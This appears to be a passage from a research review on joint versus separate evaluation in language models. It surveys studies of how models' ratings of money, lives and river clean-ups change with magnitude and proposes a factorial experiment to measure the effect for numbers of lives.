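Comparison made people significantly more responsive in the horse task (p < .05) but not in the savings task. Enke and colleagues concluded that weak responsiveness may be harder to remove than they had expected. One possible reason is that people had to compare their decisions with their own earlier answers, which may also have differed too little. For example, someone who doesn't know how much more to save at 50% interest than at 1% won't find out by answering both questions.

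### Wanting to look consistent

People who see two numbers might also adjust their answers because giving the same amount for both would look foolish or callous, even if seeing both doesn't change how much they value either outcome. This explanation applies only if people see both numbers and know that someone could compare their answers.

This explanation probably accounts for some of the difference, since an experimenter's interest is obvious when only one number varies. But a strong version of it is hard to reconcile with how often people give ties, as many did in the Spanish study of road injuries. Participants in the dinnerware replication could also easily have looked consistent by offering a little more for the set with more intact pieces.

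### What could cause the same gap in a language model?

None of this research tested language models, so the rest of this section consists of hypotheses. A model could give flatter ratings in independent prompts for several reasons that don't require feelings.

**Imitation.** Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce how people write about death. Bhatia and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 mentions of deaths in news articles and Reddit comments, using software that scores the emotional tone of words. The language became less negative and less intense as the number of deaths grew. They caution that tone doesn't directly reveal what a writer feels. Tone also differs from how much a writer values lives. Reports of large tolls may simply be drier because they are more often statistics than stories. Still, a model trained on such text could learn to associate larger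 tolls with milder language.

If imitation is the cause, the gap should already appear in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Models should also copy more specific human quirks. For instance, they might rate saving all 24 people on a boat above saving 31 out of 40 when they see each option in a separate prompt, but reverse the order when they see both together. Researchers should test this with new scenarios, because a model may recognise the ice cream and dinnerware studies and give the answer it has learned is correct.

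**Frequency in the training data.** A model might judge a number of lives by where it ranks among the numbers it has seen in similar contexts, as Olivola and Sagara propose for people. Its ratings should then change most over the range where reported numbers are most common. Starting the prompt with a list of past disasters should also shift the ratings, even if the model never rates those disasters. For example, a list of death tolls in the tens of thousands should increase the difference between its ratings of 10,000 and 50,000 deaths. Simple imitation doesn't obviously predict this effect. News reports of disasters that kill 10,000 people are also much more common than reports of rescues that save 10,000, so the rating curves for deaths and lives saved should differ in line with those frequencies.

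Comparison may make a number count for more because the rating scale is otherwise undefined. A request to rate an outcome from 0 to 100 rarely explains what 100 means. In separate prompts, the model may interpret it as "a very good outcome" whether 100 lives are saved or 10,000. If so, defining 0 as "no lives saved" and 100 as "one million lives saved", for example, should shrink the gap between joint and separate evaluation.

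That result alone would be ambiguous, because those endpoints also tell the model what range of lives to expect. Researchers could separate the two effects by stating the range without linking it to the scale. Hsee and colleagues did this in their exam study, where the scale ran from "extremely poor" to "extremely good" in every condition and only the information about exam scores changed. If the range alone makes a model's ratings rise more steeply with the number of lives, the difficulty is in judging the number, whereas if only defined endpoints do so, the difficulty is in using the scale.

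Ratings may flatten at large numbers because the scale has a maximum. A model that rates 100 lives at 95 has little room left for 10,000. If this is the cause, ratings should bunch near the top, small numbers such as 1, 5 and 20 should still receive clearly different ratings, and an open-ended scale should largely remove the flattening. A list has the same maximum, so this limit can explain a gap between evaluation modes only if the model anticipates the larger numbers and leaves room for them. Question order should therefore matter in a running history, where the model can't see later questions. Ratings would be more cramped if the model began by giving a small number a high rating than if it began with the largest number.

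A language model that is unsure how to convert lives into points might default to a typical rating such as 85. If so, its ratings should vary less with the number of lives when it reports less certainty, as people's ratings do. The spread of its repeated answers is a poor substitute for reported certainty, because the least certain language model could also give some of the most consistent answers. In the model that Enke and colleagues use, very noisy judgment makes λ, the weight on that judgment, so small that the final answer barely moves from the default.

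Comparison may make a number count for more because it lets the model do arithmetic. A model given both 100 and 10,000 can divide one by the other and space its ratings to match. If so, comparison should have as much effect for paper clips as for lives. The effect should weaken when "60 people" and "60,000 people" are replaced with "everyone on a full bus" and "everyone in a full stadium", although the model could still estimate both numbers. Ratings that match simple ratios or logarithms unusually closely would also be evidence of arithmetic.

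Comparison may matter because models tend to keep their ratings consistent with earlier ones. Developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of, which could discourage visible contradictions. Researchers could test this by putting the earlier numbers of lives in the prompt without the model's ratings of them. If the ratings of later outcomes still spread out, seeing the numbers is enough. Consistency is the better explanation if they spread out only when the earlier ratings are present, and more when the prompt attributes those ratings to the model than to someone else.

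## Do language models give flatter ratings when each outcome has its own prompt?

Language models give flatter ratings for small sums of money when each amount has its own prompt. Marks and Vollberg asked models how various gains and losses would feel. In independent prompts, a win 60 times as large typically got a rating only about twice as high. Two of the models also rated all the amounts in one list, and those ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. This is the most direct test so far of joint and separate evaluation in language models, but it concerns feelings about money, not the value of lives.

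### How the experiment worked

Marks and Vollberg adapted a game from research on people. They told the model that it was about to pick one of two shapes at random, and that it would win a stated sum if it picked the correct shape and get nothing otherwise. They then asked it to rate how it would feel if it won, using a single number from -50 ("Very Unhappy") to 50 ("Very Happy"). In another version, the model would lose the sum instead. They used 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12, each as a gain and as a loss, for a total of 40 outcomes.

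The researchers tested nine chat models from six companies in June 2026 and also used older data from one base model. Two of the chat models, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.5, rated the outcomes in all three conditions: independent prompts, a running history of earlier questions and answers, and a single list. The other seven rated them only in independent prompts.

The order of the questions varied across a model's 30 runs, but every model received the same 30 orders, so differences in order can't explain differences between models. Each run rated every outcome twice in independent prompts and once in the other two conditions.

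The researchers pooled the 30 runs and fitted one power curve to the gains and another to the losses by least squares. They then refitted the curves 2,000 times, each time drawing 30 runs at random with replacement. The refits show how stable the results are, but not whether other models or wordings would give similar ones.

### Ratings in independent prompts

All nine chat models gave flat ratings, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. The last column shows how many times higher the fitted curve is for a £12 win than for a £0.20 win.

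| Model | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses | Rating of £12 win ÷ rating of £0.20 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| gemini-3-flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| llama-4-maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| llama-3.1-70b | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
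| gpt-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 3.4 |

Claude's fitted rating is about 24 for winning 20 pence and 27 for winning £12. Its curve is close to a step.

The scale's upper limit can't explain Claude's flat curve, because a rating of 27 leaves almost half the positive side unused. It may explain some of the flatness in other models. Gemini's ratings averaged about 38 for wins of up to £2 and reached the maximum of 50 for wins of £6 or more, so they couldn't rise any further. Its ratings of losses were well short of the scale's lower limit, averaging about -10 for losses of up to £2 and -26 for losses of £6 or more, and their exponent was higher.

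Gemini was also one of eight models that rated a £1 gain more intensely than a £1 loss. Marks and Vollberg call this "silicon gain amplification". People, by contrast, usually give losses more weight when they choose between gambles. If models treat lives in a similar way, a curve fitted to their ratings of lives saved will not describe how they rate deaths.

The base model, llama-3.1-405b, also gave flat ratings, with an exponent of about 0.07, so assistant training can't be the only cause. This evidence is preliminary because the provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, and the researchers had to use 60 runs with an older prompt that didn't mention the 50% chance of winning. They also tested the model only with independent prompts, so we don't know whether comparing outcomes would have made its ratings steeper.

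### What comparison changed

The next table gives the exponents for the two models tested in every condition, with gains before the slash and losses after it. In the stock-trading task, the model was asked to imagine seeing a share price rise or fall by between 0.2% and 12%, and to rate how it would feel to discover that it owned the stock.

| Task and model | Independent prompts | Running history | Single list |
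|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, gpt-5-nano | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.34 / 0.45 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Gambling, kimi-k2.5 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| Stocks, gpt-5-nano | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Stocks, kimi-k2.5 | 0.30 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

These differences are large. The largest amount was 60 times the smallest, and across that range the rating grows by a factor of about 2.1 (60^0.18) with an exponent of 0.18, about 6 with an exponent of 0.45, and about 49 with an exponent of 0.95.

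In independent prompts, Kimi's fitted ratings for wins were about 13 for £0.20 and 30 for £12. They were 4 and 44 with a running history, and 1 and 50 in a list. Comparison lowered the rating of the smallest win and raised that of the largest, much as it lowered payments for the mildest injury and raised them for the worst in the Spanish study.

The two models seem to have produced nearly straight lines in different ways. In the gambling list, kimi stretched the amounts to fill the scale, with £12 at the top. In 25 of its 30 runs, gpt-5-nano repeated the amount, rounded to a whole number, so winning £12 got a rating of 12 and losing £12 got -12. The other five runs used a steeper straight line. In independent prompts, gpt-5-nano's fitted rating for winning £12 was about 40. It repeated the amount less often with stocks, in 13 of 30 runs.

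Marks and Vollberg treat the repeated amounts as legitimate ratings, and these ratings do keep the outcomes in proportion. But they are weak evidence that comparing the wins gave gpt-5-nano a better sense of how good each one would feel. Repeating the amounts also works only when they fit on the scale, and large numbers of lives would not.

A list may invite evenly spaced answers. The amounts in this study allow a partial check because they were unevenly spaced, with ten of the 20 at £2 or less. If a model had ranked the wins and spread them evenly up to 50, £2 would have received about 25. Ratings proportional to money would give it about 8, and kimi's fitted curve gives it 9. So the list ratings followed the amounts and not just their order. They don't rule out the simpler possibility that a list prompts a model to match the largest amount to the top of the scale and rate the others relative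 to it. If so, adding a £120 win would sharply lower the rating of £12.

The running history is better evidence that comparison matters, since the model still gives one rating at a time. With the history, exponents were two to three times as high as in independent prompts for the gambles, and roughly one and a half to two times as high for the stocks. In the gambling task, the history could also include the model's choices between gambles, which show amounts side by side. But in the stock task, the researchers left choices out of the history, and the ratings still became steeper.

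But individual runs vary a lot around these averages. With a running history, some runs of the same model produced nearly straight lines, others produced near-steps, and others rose steadily before levelling off, so an average exponent of 0.5 may describe few of them. One possible reason is that the first few ratings set a standard for the rest, and they depend on which amounts happen to come up first.

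Earlier ratings could also affect later ones without the model actually comparing the outcomes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies judging models that can see a previous judge's score for an earlier draft, and warns that such scores compromise their independence. But ratings became steeper when the prompt included a running history. If models were simply staying close to the numbers already in the prompt, the ratings should have become flatter, so that kind of anchoring can't be the main explanation.

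### Are models flatter than people?

Marks and Vollberg describe the models' ratings in independent prompts as more compressed than the standard human exponent of 0.88 would imply. That comparison is misleading because the human exponent comes from choices between gambles, where people always have at least two outcomes to compare.

A better comparison is *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016), the study the game came from. It analysed the answers of 56 people in London who played for real money with the same range of amounts. Their average exponent was 0.51 when they predicted how they would feel and 0.43 when they reported how they felt after the outcome. People answered in blocks of 40 to 48 questions and could remember earlier ones, so this was most like a running history, where the two models had exponents between 0.34 and 0.56.

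On this measure, gpt-5-nano and kimi resemble people fairly closely. Nobody in the human study rated just one amount, so we can't say whether people's ratings would have been as flat as the models' in that condition. Most of the models also differed from people in rating gains more intensely than losses, whereas Charpentier and colleagues found that people felt both equally strongly.

### Ratings and choices

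The models also chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts. When each choice had its own prompt, gpt-5-nano took 99.9% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the guaranteed amount and 0.2% of those worth less. Four other models were nearly as consistent, but llama-4-maverick and gpt-4o-mini were much less so.

These choices would make little sense if gpt-5-nano valued money as its separate ratings suggest. Its fitted ratings are about 21 for winning £0.20 and 40 for winning £12. If it chose whichever option had the higher average rating, it would prefer a guaranteed £0.20 to a 50% chance of £12, which has an average rating of about 20 but an average payout of £6.

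To test the connection more carefully, the researchers tried to predict each run's choices from its own fitted ratings, and compared these predictions with ones based directly on the amounts of money. They allowed gains, losses and guaranteed amounts to carry different weights. For gpt-5-nano, the predictions from ratings were much worse than those from money in independent prompts and with a running history. In the gambling list, the two did about equally well, as expected, because the ratings were almost a straight line and so differed little from the amounts themselves.

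Kimi's ratings predicted its gambling choices better than money did only in the running-history condition, which is the most relevant one because Kimi has access to its earlier ratings when it chooses. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a separate money-based model to each run, so it may have reflected only differences in Kimi's attitude to risk between runs. In the stock task, the advantage was not statistically significant even before this correction.

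The models' choices don't match their separate ratings, but the choices differ from the ratings in both mode and format, so the mismatch doesn't show that the ratings are meaningless. For the same reason, Marks and Vollberg don't take it as evidence that models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions. More context didn't always improve the choices. With a running history, kimi took 74% of the favourable gambles and 26% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 94% and 10% in independent prompts.

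### How much weight the result can bear

The main weakness is that only two models went through every condition. This shows that comparison can make a model's ratings steeper, but not that it usually does. Models can respond to context in opposite ways. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judging models rated an answer either alone or with other answers in view. On two sets of questions, Mistral's model tended to rate an answer higher when the other answers were correct and lower when they were wrong, while models from the Gemma and Llama families did the reverse. Data collection for both of Marks and Vollberg's tasks cost only about $70, so testing more models would be cheap.

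The list prompt also differed from the independent prompts in ways unrelated to comparison. It asked for whole numbers and gave an example answer with ratings of 20, -15 and 8, which might have influenced how widely the model spread its ratings. But it also told the model to treat every outcome as a separate, independent scenario. A model that strictly followed this instruction would have given the same ratings as in the independent prompts, so the straight lines appeared despite it.

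We also don't know how much the models reasoned before answering. The researchers asked for only a number, but they left reasoning settings at each provider's default and allowed long responses, so some models could work through the question first. If the straight lines come from deliberate calculation, turning reasoning off might weaken the effect of comparison. Reasoning doesn't clearly explain the differences between models in independent prompts. Neither gpt-4o-mini nor llama-4-maverick has a reasoning step, but gpt-4o-mini gave some of the flattest ratings, while llama-4-maverick had the highest exponent for losses.

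Data quality is less of a concern. The researchers excluded no runs from the main experiment, and only 33 ratings were missing. They corrected 25 ratings from grok-4.3 because their software had picked out the wrong number from the model's answers. An automatic check also flagged many of gpt-5-nano's list ratings for repeating the amount, but removing those ratings made the curve slightly straighter.

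A low exponent could also come from a fixed jump in the rating for winning anything at all. The power curve has to start at zero, and the researchers compared it only with other lines and curves that start at zero. Suppose a model gives 20 points for winning anything and another 1.5 points per pound. It would rate £0.20 at about 20 and £12 at 38, close to gpt-5-nano's fitted ratings. A power curve fitted to these ratings would have a low exponent, even though each extra pound adds as much as the last. Charpentier and colleagues tested lines with such a jump and found that curves fitted people's ratings better. Marks and Vollberg have published their data, so someone could run the same test on the models. If a line with a jump fitted better, the ratings would still only double over the 60-fold range, but because of the jump rather than because each extra pound adds less.

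That jump is plausible because the question was about feelings. Winning is pleasant in itself, and someone who is delighted to win £12 might be quite pleased to win 20 pence. We wouldn't expect the first feeling to be 60 times as strong as the second, so a low exponent here isn't necessarily a mistake. A question about how valuable an outcome is could produce a steeper curve even in independent prompts, so it is risky to apply these exponents to lives.

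The choice of scale may also matter. Marks and Vollberg used only one, and they call wider or unbounded scales an obvious next test. Changing the scale does alter the scores that models give to text. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, shifting the range of numbers lowered results on one benchmark by 7.5 points with everything else unchanged. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three scoring tasks and found that changing a scale's format, range or sign moved normalised scores by about 0.10 on average and put about a fifth of the texts in a different category. Neither study measured a magnitude exponent, but given their results, it is unsafe to assume that an exponent found on one scale would appear on another.

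### Evidence from other tasks

gpt-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023, showed the same pattern in an informal test. The tester asked what share of revenue a company should spend on a problem that makes each affected employee lose one day of work a week, and varied the share of the workforce affected. When the tester asked each question in a separate chat, the model's answer stopped rising once more than 25% of the workforce was affected. The answer kept rising when all the questions were in one chat.

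This evidence is only suggestive, because the tester worked quickly, used one model, and asked the questions in the single chat in ascending order, which may have hinted that the answers should rise too. But the separate answers stayed flat when the tester let the model reason first. They also barely changed when the affected employees couldn't work at all rather than losing one day a week, so the model was insensitive to how severe the problem was as well as how many employees it affected.

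Asking for prices tests this on a scale with no fixed maximum. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one kind of question, the model estimated the most the person would pay for a single item. In another, it was given two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

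If a model has one consistent set of values, its answers about options in separate prompts should agree with its answers when the options share a prompt. Suppose that, in separate prompts, it estimates that a person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $420 for another. If the first costs $250 and the second $350, the person would gain $50 of value from the first and $70 from the second. With both flights in one prompt, the model should therefore answer that the second could become $20 more expensive before the person was indifferent between them.

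Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to each question, so that random variation wouldn't be mistaken for inconsistency, and then looked for the values that best fitted all the averages. Large disagreements remained, particularly between questions about one item and questions about two. They conclude that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise the answers. Both kinds of question asked for dollar amounts, which have no maximum, so a capped scale can't explain the disagreement. However, the study doesn't show that separate prices are flatter, and the disagreement could arise because some questions asked for a price and others for a change in price.

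Researchers who use models to judge text have found ratings that are closer to flat. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the study's reference standard favoured one answer. When GPT-5 saw the answers in these pairs side by side, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and agreed with the reference standard in 78.5%.

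Better models won't necessarily close this gap. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two models judge descriptions of a simulated landing craft. The stronger model was more accurate than the weaker one at ranking the descriptions as a group but less accurate at scoring them separately, because its scores clustered near the ends of the scale. About half of the pairs tied in its separate scores, compared with 2.7% in its group rankings.

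Comparing two answers can also lead a model to prefer one when there is little difference between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored the two answers in each pair separately, and the average gap on a 10-point scale was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. The models still picked winners when they had to choose, but for many of the closest pairs the winner changed when the researchers repeated the question.

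## Does the same hold for numbers of lives, and how could it be tested?

No published study appears to have varied the number of lives saved under both joint and separate evaluation in language models. Researchers have varied the number of people in need, the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, and the size of a region whose rivers would be cleaned up. Models often responded weakly to the number in need and the size of the region when each prompt gave only one value. Their answers could plausibly also change little with the number of lives saved, but these studies can't settle the question.

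### One hungry child or three million

Raiyan (2026) came closest to testing this in *Narrative over Numbers*, running ten experiments on 16 models. In most of them, Raiyan told the model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and asked how many dollars it would donate to help hungry children. One experiment varied the number of children in need from 1 to 3,000,000, with one number per prompt. The average donation fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, which gives an exponent of about -0.02 between those two points.

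That result does not necessarily show extreme insensitivity to lives, because the prompts varied how many children were in need rather than how many a donation would save. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so a donor who cares only about saving lives has no reason to give more when more children are hungry. The prompts also differed in more than number, since the single child was "Amara, aged 6" and the millions were unnamed.

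Raiyan also told the models to answer as a participant in a behavioural economics study, "naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that gives a flat curve after that instruction may just be imitating people. The models also varied a lot. The number of children explained a third of the variation in one Llama model's donations, but none of it for models from IBM and Alibaba.

Some prompts added a comparison to make the number easier to grasp, for example that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. With the comparison, models gave somewhat more for the two largest numbers, as the evaluability explanation predicts, but donations still fell as the number grew.

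Another of Raiyan's experiments avoids some of these problems. Models could donate towards medical treatment for either one child or eight children whose lives were in danger. When the prompt gave no names or other personal details, models donated an average of $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. When the prompt included each child's story, the averages were $3.60 and $3.59. The money would go to the children described, so the number of children is closer to a number of lives saved. But the donation still had a limit of $5, and the models were still playing the part of a person.

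In another experiment, Raiyan compared joint and separate evaluation using Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and a food crisis affecting millions. In separate prompts, models gave $2.94 to Rokia and $2.78 for the crisis. When both appeared in the same prompt, models divided $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the crisis and themselves, giving $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund.

Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation weakened the preference for the single child, because the average joint donation ($2.85) fell between the two separate averages. But the gap between donations to Rokia and to the millions grew from 16 cents in separate evaluation to $1.19 when models divided the money between them, which suggests the opposite. A shared budget can widen a gap by itself, and Rokia had a story while the fund did not, so the wider gap isn't good evidence that comparison makes models less sensitive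 to number either. To find out, Raiyan would have had to vary the number of lives and the evaluation mode in the same experiment.

### Lives saved against lives sacrificed

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. Each dilemma included both numbers, and the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models became more likely to act as the ratio improved. For example, the probability that Meta's LLaMA-3.2-90B would act rose from about 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best.

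When Yang and colleagues put the same dilemmas in images, many of the curves flattened. LLaMA's probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio, although checks showed that the models could read the text in the images. So a model can read two numbers and still hardly use them in its decision.

The study has no separate condition, and adding one would be hard because a dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others needs both numbers. The answers also depend on both how much the model values lives and how reluctant it is to cause deaths. If a model chooses the sacrifice only 60% of the time when it would save ten people for each one killed, it may still value ten lives far more than one but object to killing. Research on fitted utilities, such as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, avoids this problem by asking about outcomes like "60 humans saved", but it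 covers only joint evaluation because the model chooses between outcomes.

### Cleaner rivers in 25 times the area

The most careful measurement of how a model's separate valuations change with quantity concerns water quality. Alexander and Kling adapted a survey that economists had given to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. The survey graded water quality from level 1 (natural) to level 6 (extremely degraded). Each policy would improve every area by one level, bring every area to level 3 or better, or bring every area to level 2 or better. It would apply to the household's own watershed (the land that drains into its local rivers), another watershed of the same size, or the full study region, which included the household's own watershed and was roughly 25 times as large.

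Each prompt described one of these nine policies and a yearly tax that would last five years. It told the model to advise a family of four on a stated income. The model could reason as much as it liked but had to finish with a vote of Yes or No. Alexander and Kling used ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three incomes, and repeated every question ten times with each of six models, for a total of 16,200 votes. They then fitted a curve to the votes:

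P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

Here t is the tax, α reflects support when the tax is zero, and β is how quickly support falls as the tax rises. The curve passes through one half when t = α/β, so α/β is the estimated willingness to pay.

The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score. For these tests, they took a model's valuation to be the lowest of the ten taxes at which fewer than half of its votes were yes, which is simpler than using the fitted curve. Neither model valued a more thorough clean-up below a less thorough one in those tests, or the full region below the household's own watershed. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, valued the region below the watershed it contains in five of eight comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini voted yes so often at every tax that most of their valuations couldn't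 be estimated.

The table gives values from the fitted curves for a household earning $75,000. It leaves out GPT-5.6 Terra's values for the most thorough clean-up, which were above the highest tax in both areas.

| Improvement | Model | Own watershed | Full region | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level everywhere | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | +27% |
| One level everywhere | GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | +27% |
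| At least level 3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −13% |
| At least level 3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,184 | $1,747 | +48% |
| At least level 2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,808 | $1,753 | −3% |

For the one-level improvement, increasing the area 25-fold raised both models' valuations by about 27%, which gives an exponent of roughly 0.07. The published standard errors are consistent with a rise of about 2% to nearly 60%, but even the top of that range gives an exponent of only 0.14. Claude Sonnet 5's two decreases are small enough to be noise.

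A curve this flat can still pass the scope tests, because they check only the order of the valuations. Even a model that would pay the same for both areas would pass. The scoring could also miss a small decrease that fell between two of the ten tax amounts, which may be why Claude Sonnet 5 passed despite the two decreases in its fitted values. Alexander and Kling left a comparison unscored when a model still mostly voted yes at $3,000 for both policies.

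A household also has good reasons not to value a larger area proportionally more. It gets most of its benefit from rivers nearby, and it has a limited income. Under strict proportionality, Claude Sonnet 5's $1,155 would have become almost $29,000 a year, well over a third of what the family earned, and it would have been a mistake to recommend that.

Still, distance and income may not explain all of the flatness. Claude Sonnet 5 valued a one-level improvement in a single watershed elsewhere at $462. Extending the policy from the household's own watershed to the full region adds about 24 times as much land elsewhere, but raised the model's valuation by only $308. GPT-5.6 Terra valued the single watershed at $925 and the extension at $443. These differences are noisy, and a family that can already fish near home may have less use for another clean river, but it is still odd to value one distant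 watershed more than the much larger extension.

The people in the original survey gave answers at least as flat, averaging $316 for their own watershed and $300 for the full region, although their own watersheds varied in size. The models did respond strongly to income. Between household incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the two newest models' valuations rose with an exponent of 1.0 to 2.2, so they could clearly use a number that appeared in a separate prompt.

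This result is limited evidence about lives for two reasons. There was no joint condition, so we can't tell whether seeing both areas would have made the valuations steeper. Flat valuations are also much harder to justify for lives than for area. A household can run out of uses for clean rivers, but the ten-thousandth person a programme saves has as much to lose as the first. A model whose flat valuations of area were sensible might therefore give much steeper ones for lives, or it might apply the same rule of thumb to both.

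At the $75,000 income, the votes on the full region came a week after the votes on single watersheds. Both new models ran under undated names, so the provider could have changed either model in between, which leaves a small doubt about the data.

### A direct test

A decisive experiment would vary only the number of lives and the evaluation mode. Each prompt would describe a programme that is certain to save some number of strangers, from 1 to 1,000,000. In separate evaluation, the prompt would describe only that programme. In joint evaluation, it would also describe a second programme that saves a different number, but would still ask the model to evaluate only one of them, so the model would give one answer in each mode. This avoids a weakness of Marks and Vollberg's list condition, where writing a column of ratings might have encouraged the model to space them evenly. Background text about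 the agency running the programme could make the separate prompts as long as the joint ones.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Number of lives | 1, 5, 10, 300, 1,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 |
| Evaluation mode | One programme in view, or two |
| Response format | Rating from 0 to 100, score with no maximum, or sum of money |
| Companion programme | Another number at random, shown first or second at random |
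| Reasoning | Off or on |
| Scenario | 20 newly written ones |

With ten repeats of each combination, this comes to 16,800 prompts per model, slightly more than Alexander and Kling sent to six models combined. The numbers of lives are deliberately spaced unevenly, because if they were all powers of ten, a model that just ranked the outcomes and spread its ratings evenly would look the same as one that took logarithms.

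**Response formats.** All three formats work in both modes, so a change of format can't be mistaken for an effect of comparison. For the sum of money, the model should state the most that a national government ought to spend, because a government is much less likely than a household to run out. The model may recall the standard value that government agencies put on a life and multiply it by the number of lives. Its sums would then be proportional in both modes even if its ratings were flat, which would suggest that the flatness comes from how the model uses rating scales.

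Erlandsson also used forced choices. A forced choice needs two options, so researchers can run it only as an extra joint condition. Ratings can't replace it, because people who rate two options as equally attractive still tend to choose the one that is better on the attribute they consider more important. The closest separate counterpart to a forced choice is a Yes or No vote at a stated cost, as in the water survey. Alexander and Kling always listed No first, and they acknowledge that a habit of voting yes could have flattened some models' curves, so a test on lives should swap the order of the two answers.

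If 1,000 lives always appeared next to 10, it would always look large. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tests for a similar context effect in models used as judges. Choosing the other number at random should average out most of this effect, but not at the ends of the range, because one life can only appear next to a larger number and a million only next to a smaller one. This contrast could make the curve steeper in joint evaluation even if models gave the number no more weight there. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis using only the middle numbers, pairing each with a smaller number half the time and a larger one the other half.

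Switching reasoning on and off with the provider's own setting is safer than asking for it in the prompt, because the wording of the request could easily decide the result of an experiment on lives. When Raiyan told models to think step by step, including about how many people could be helped, their preference for the single child over the millions grew from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. When the instructions mentioned lives saved per dollar and total welfare, the preference disappeared. Reasoning can also shift every answer without changing the slope. Letting Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o reason before they named a maximum tax multiplied their answers by 2.8 and 2.3, respectively.

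New scenarios make a model less likely to recognise a famous study, such as the one on oil ponds. Varying irrelevant details, such as the country and the hazard, also helps, because the number is then not the only difference between two programmes. The programme that saves one life should be described as saving "one person", with no name or age. The main experiment should leave out how many people are at risk, because the model could compare the number saved with that figure even when each programme has its own prompt.

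### How to read the results

The quantity of interest is the interaction between number and mode, meaning how much more steeply value rises with the number of lives when another programme is in view. For answers with no maximum, researchers can estimate it with

log v = a + b × J + ρ × log N + γ × J × log N

where v is the answer, N is the number of lives, and J is 0 in separate evaluation and 1 in joint evaluation. The magnitude exponent is ρ in separate evaluation and ρ + γ in joint evaluation, so γ is the effect of comparison on the exponent. The term b captures any tendency to give higher or lower answers across the board when two programmes are in view.

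The table shows three invented sets of scores on a scale with no maximum.

| Invented model | Mode | 1 life | 1,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | Separate | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.1 |
| Model X | Joint | 1 | 63 | 3,981 | 0.6 |
| Model Y | Separate | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.1 |
| Model Y | Joint | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Model Z | Separate | 1 | 63 | 3,981 | 0.6 |
| Model Z | Joint | 2 | 126 | 7,962 | 0.6 |

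Model X shows the pattern we would expect from the human experiments and the money ratings. A millionfold rise in lives multiplies its score by 4 in separate evaluation and by almost 4,000 in joint evaluation, so γ is 0.5. Model Y's ratings are flat in both modes. Joint evaluation halves every score but doesn't change the exponent, so γ is zero. Model Z responds equally strongly to the number of lives in both modes, so its γ is also zero.

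Model Z also shows why the interaction has to be tested on the logarithms of the scores. Joint evaluation doubles every score the model gives, so the rise between one life and a million is 3,980 points in separate evaluation and 7,960 in joint evaluation. Someone analyzing the raw points would wrongly conclude that comparison had doubled the model's sensitivity to the number of lives.

The response formats then help explain any interaction. If γ is large for ratings from 0 to 100 but close to zero for scores with no maximum, the limited scale is probably responsible. If γ is large in all three formats, the model does seem to give the number more weight when it can compare. If γ shrinks when reasoning is off, the effect probably depends on deliberate calculation.

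The margin of error on γ should come from the differences between the 20 scenarios, because the ten repeats of each prompt show only how much a model's answers vary from run to run, not whether the result would hold for another flood or epidemic. A claim about language models in general would also require testing many models. Recording predictions in advance, as Alexander and Kling did before their second round of votes, would also help, because with this many conditions a pattern could easily appear by chance.

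### Why a scale from 0 to 100 can't cover a million lives

If a model values lives in exact proportion to their number and gives a million lives the top rating of 100, it should give 100,000 lives a 10 and 10,000 lives a 1. A thousand lives should get 0.1 and a single life 0.0001, and on a scale of whole numbers both round to 0. The ratings would show no difference between saving one person and saving a thousand, even though the model values saving the thousand 1,000 times as much.

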